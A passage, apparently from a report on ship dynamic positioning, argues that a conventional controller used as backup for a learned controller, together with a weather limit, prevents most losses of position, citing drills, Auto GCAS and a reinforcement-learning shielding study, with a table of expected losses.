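Drills are still worthwhile, and a ship with two controllers could make them routine. The crew could put the conventional controller in command for a few hours each week, in mild weather and away from other structures, and then practise with the joystick. This would also show whether the backup had stopped working properly. Rough-weather drills are better done in a simulator. Town and colleagues list drills as a source of data for the time to safely terminate, so the crew should record how long each step takes.

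### A limited backup can still prevent most of the harm

A backup can be useful without matching the main controller. Auto GCAS can't fly a mission or land an F-16, but its one recovery manoeuvre was enough to save an unconscious student pilot in a case Hobbs and colleagues describe.

A small simulation in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar evidence. A program had to cross a grid without slipping into lava, and a shield blocked any move that was too risky. The shield did not help choose the route, yet programs that trained with it broke the safety rule only a few times. A program without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

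How much the ship benefits from the backup depends on staying within the backup's limits. The table uses the failure rates above and assumes that the conventional controller prevents a loss of position in 99% of failures below 250 kN and in none above it. It counts only losses of position that begin with a failure of the learned controller.

| Arrangement | Hours worked out of 10,000 | Expected losses of position |
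|---|---|---|
| **No backup, work up to 400 kN** | 9,200 | 2.0 |
| **No backup, work up to 250 kN** | 8,000 | 0.8 |
| **Backup, work up to 400 kN** | 9,200 | 1.2 |
| **Backup, work up to 250 kN** | 8,000 | 0.008 |
| **Backup, 250 kN limit ignored for a tenth of the rougher hours** | 8,120 | 0.13 |

The backup alone prevents 40% of the losses and the weather limit alone 60%, but together they prevent more than 99%. Working just 120 extra hours beyond the limit makes a loss of position 16 times as likely, and a crew under pressure to finish a job could easily do that. It would be safer for the software to sound the stop-work alarm early enough to allow for worsening weather, and to hand over to the conventional controller before the force reaches 250 kN, even if the learned controller seems to be holding position.
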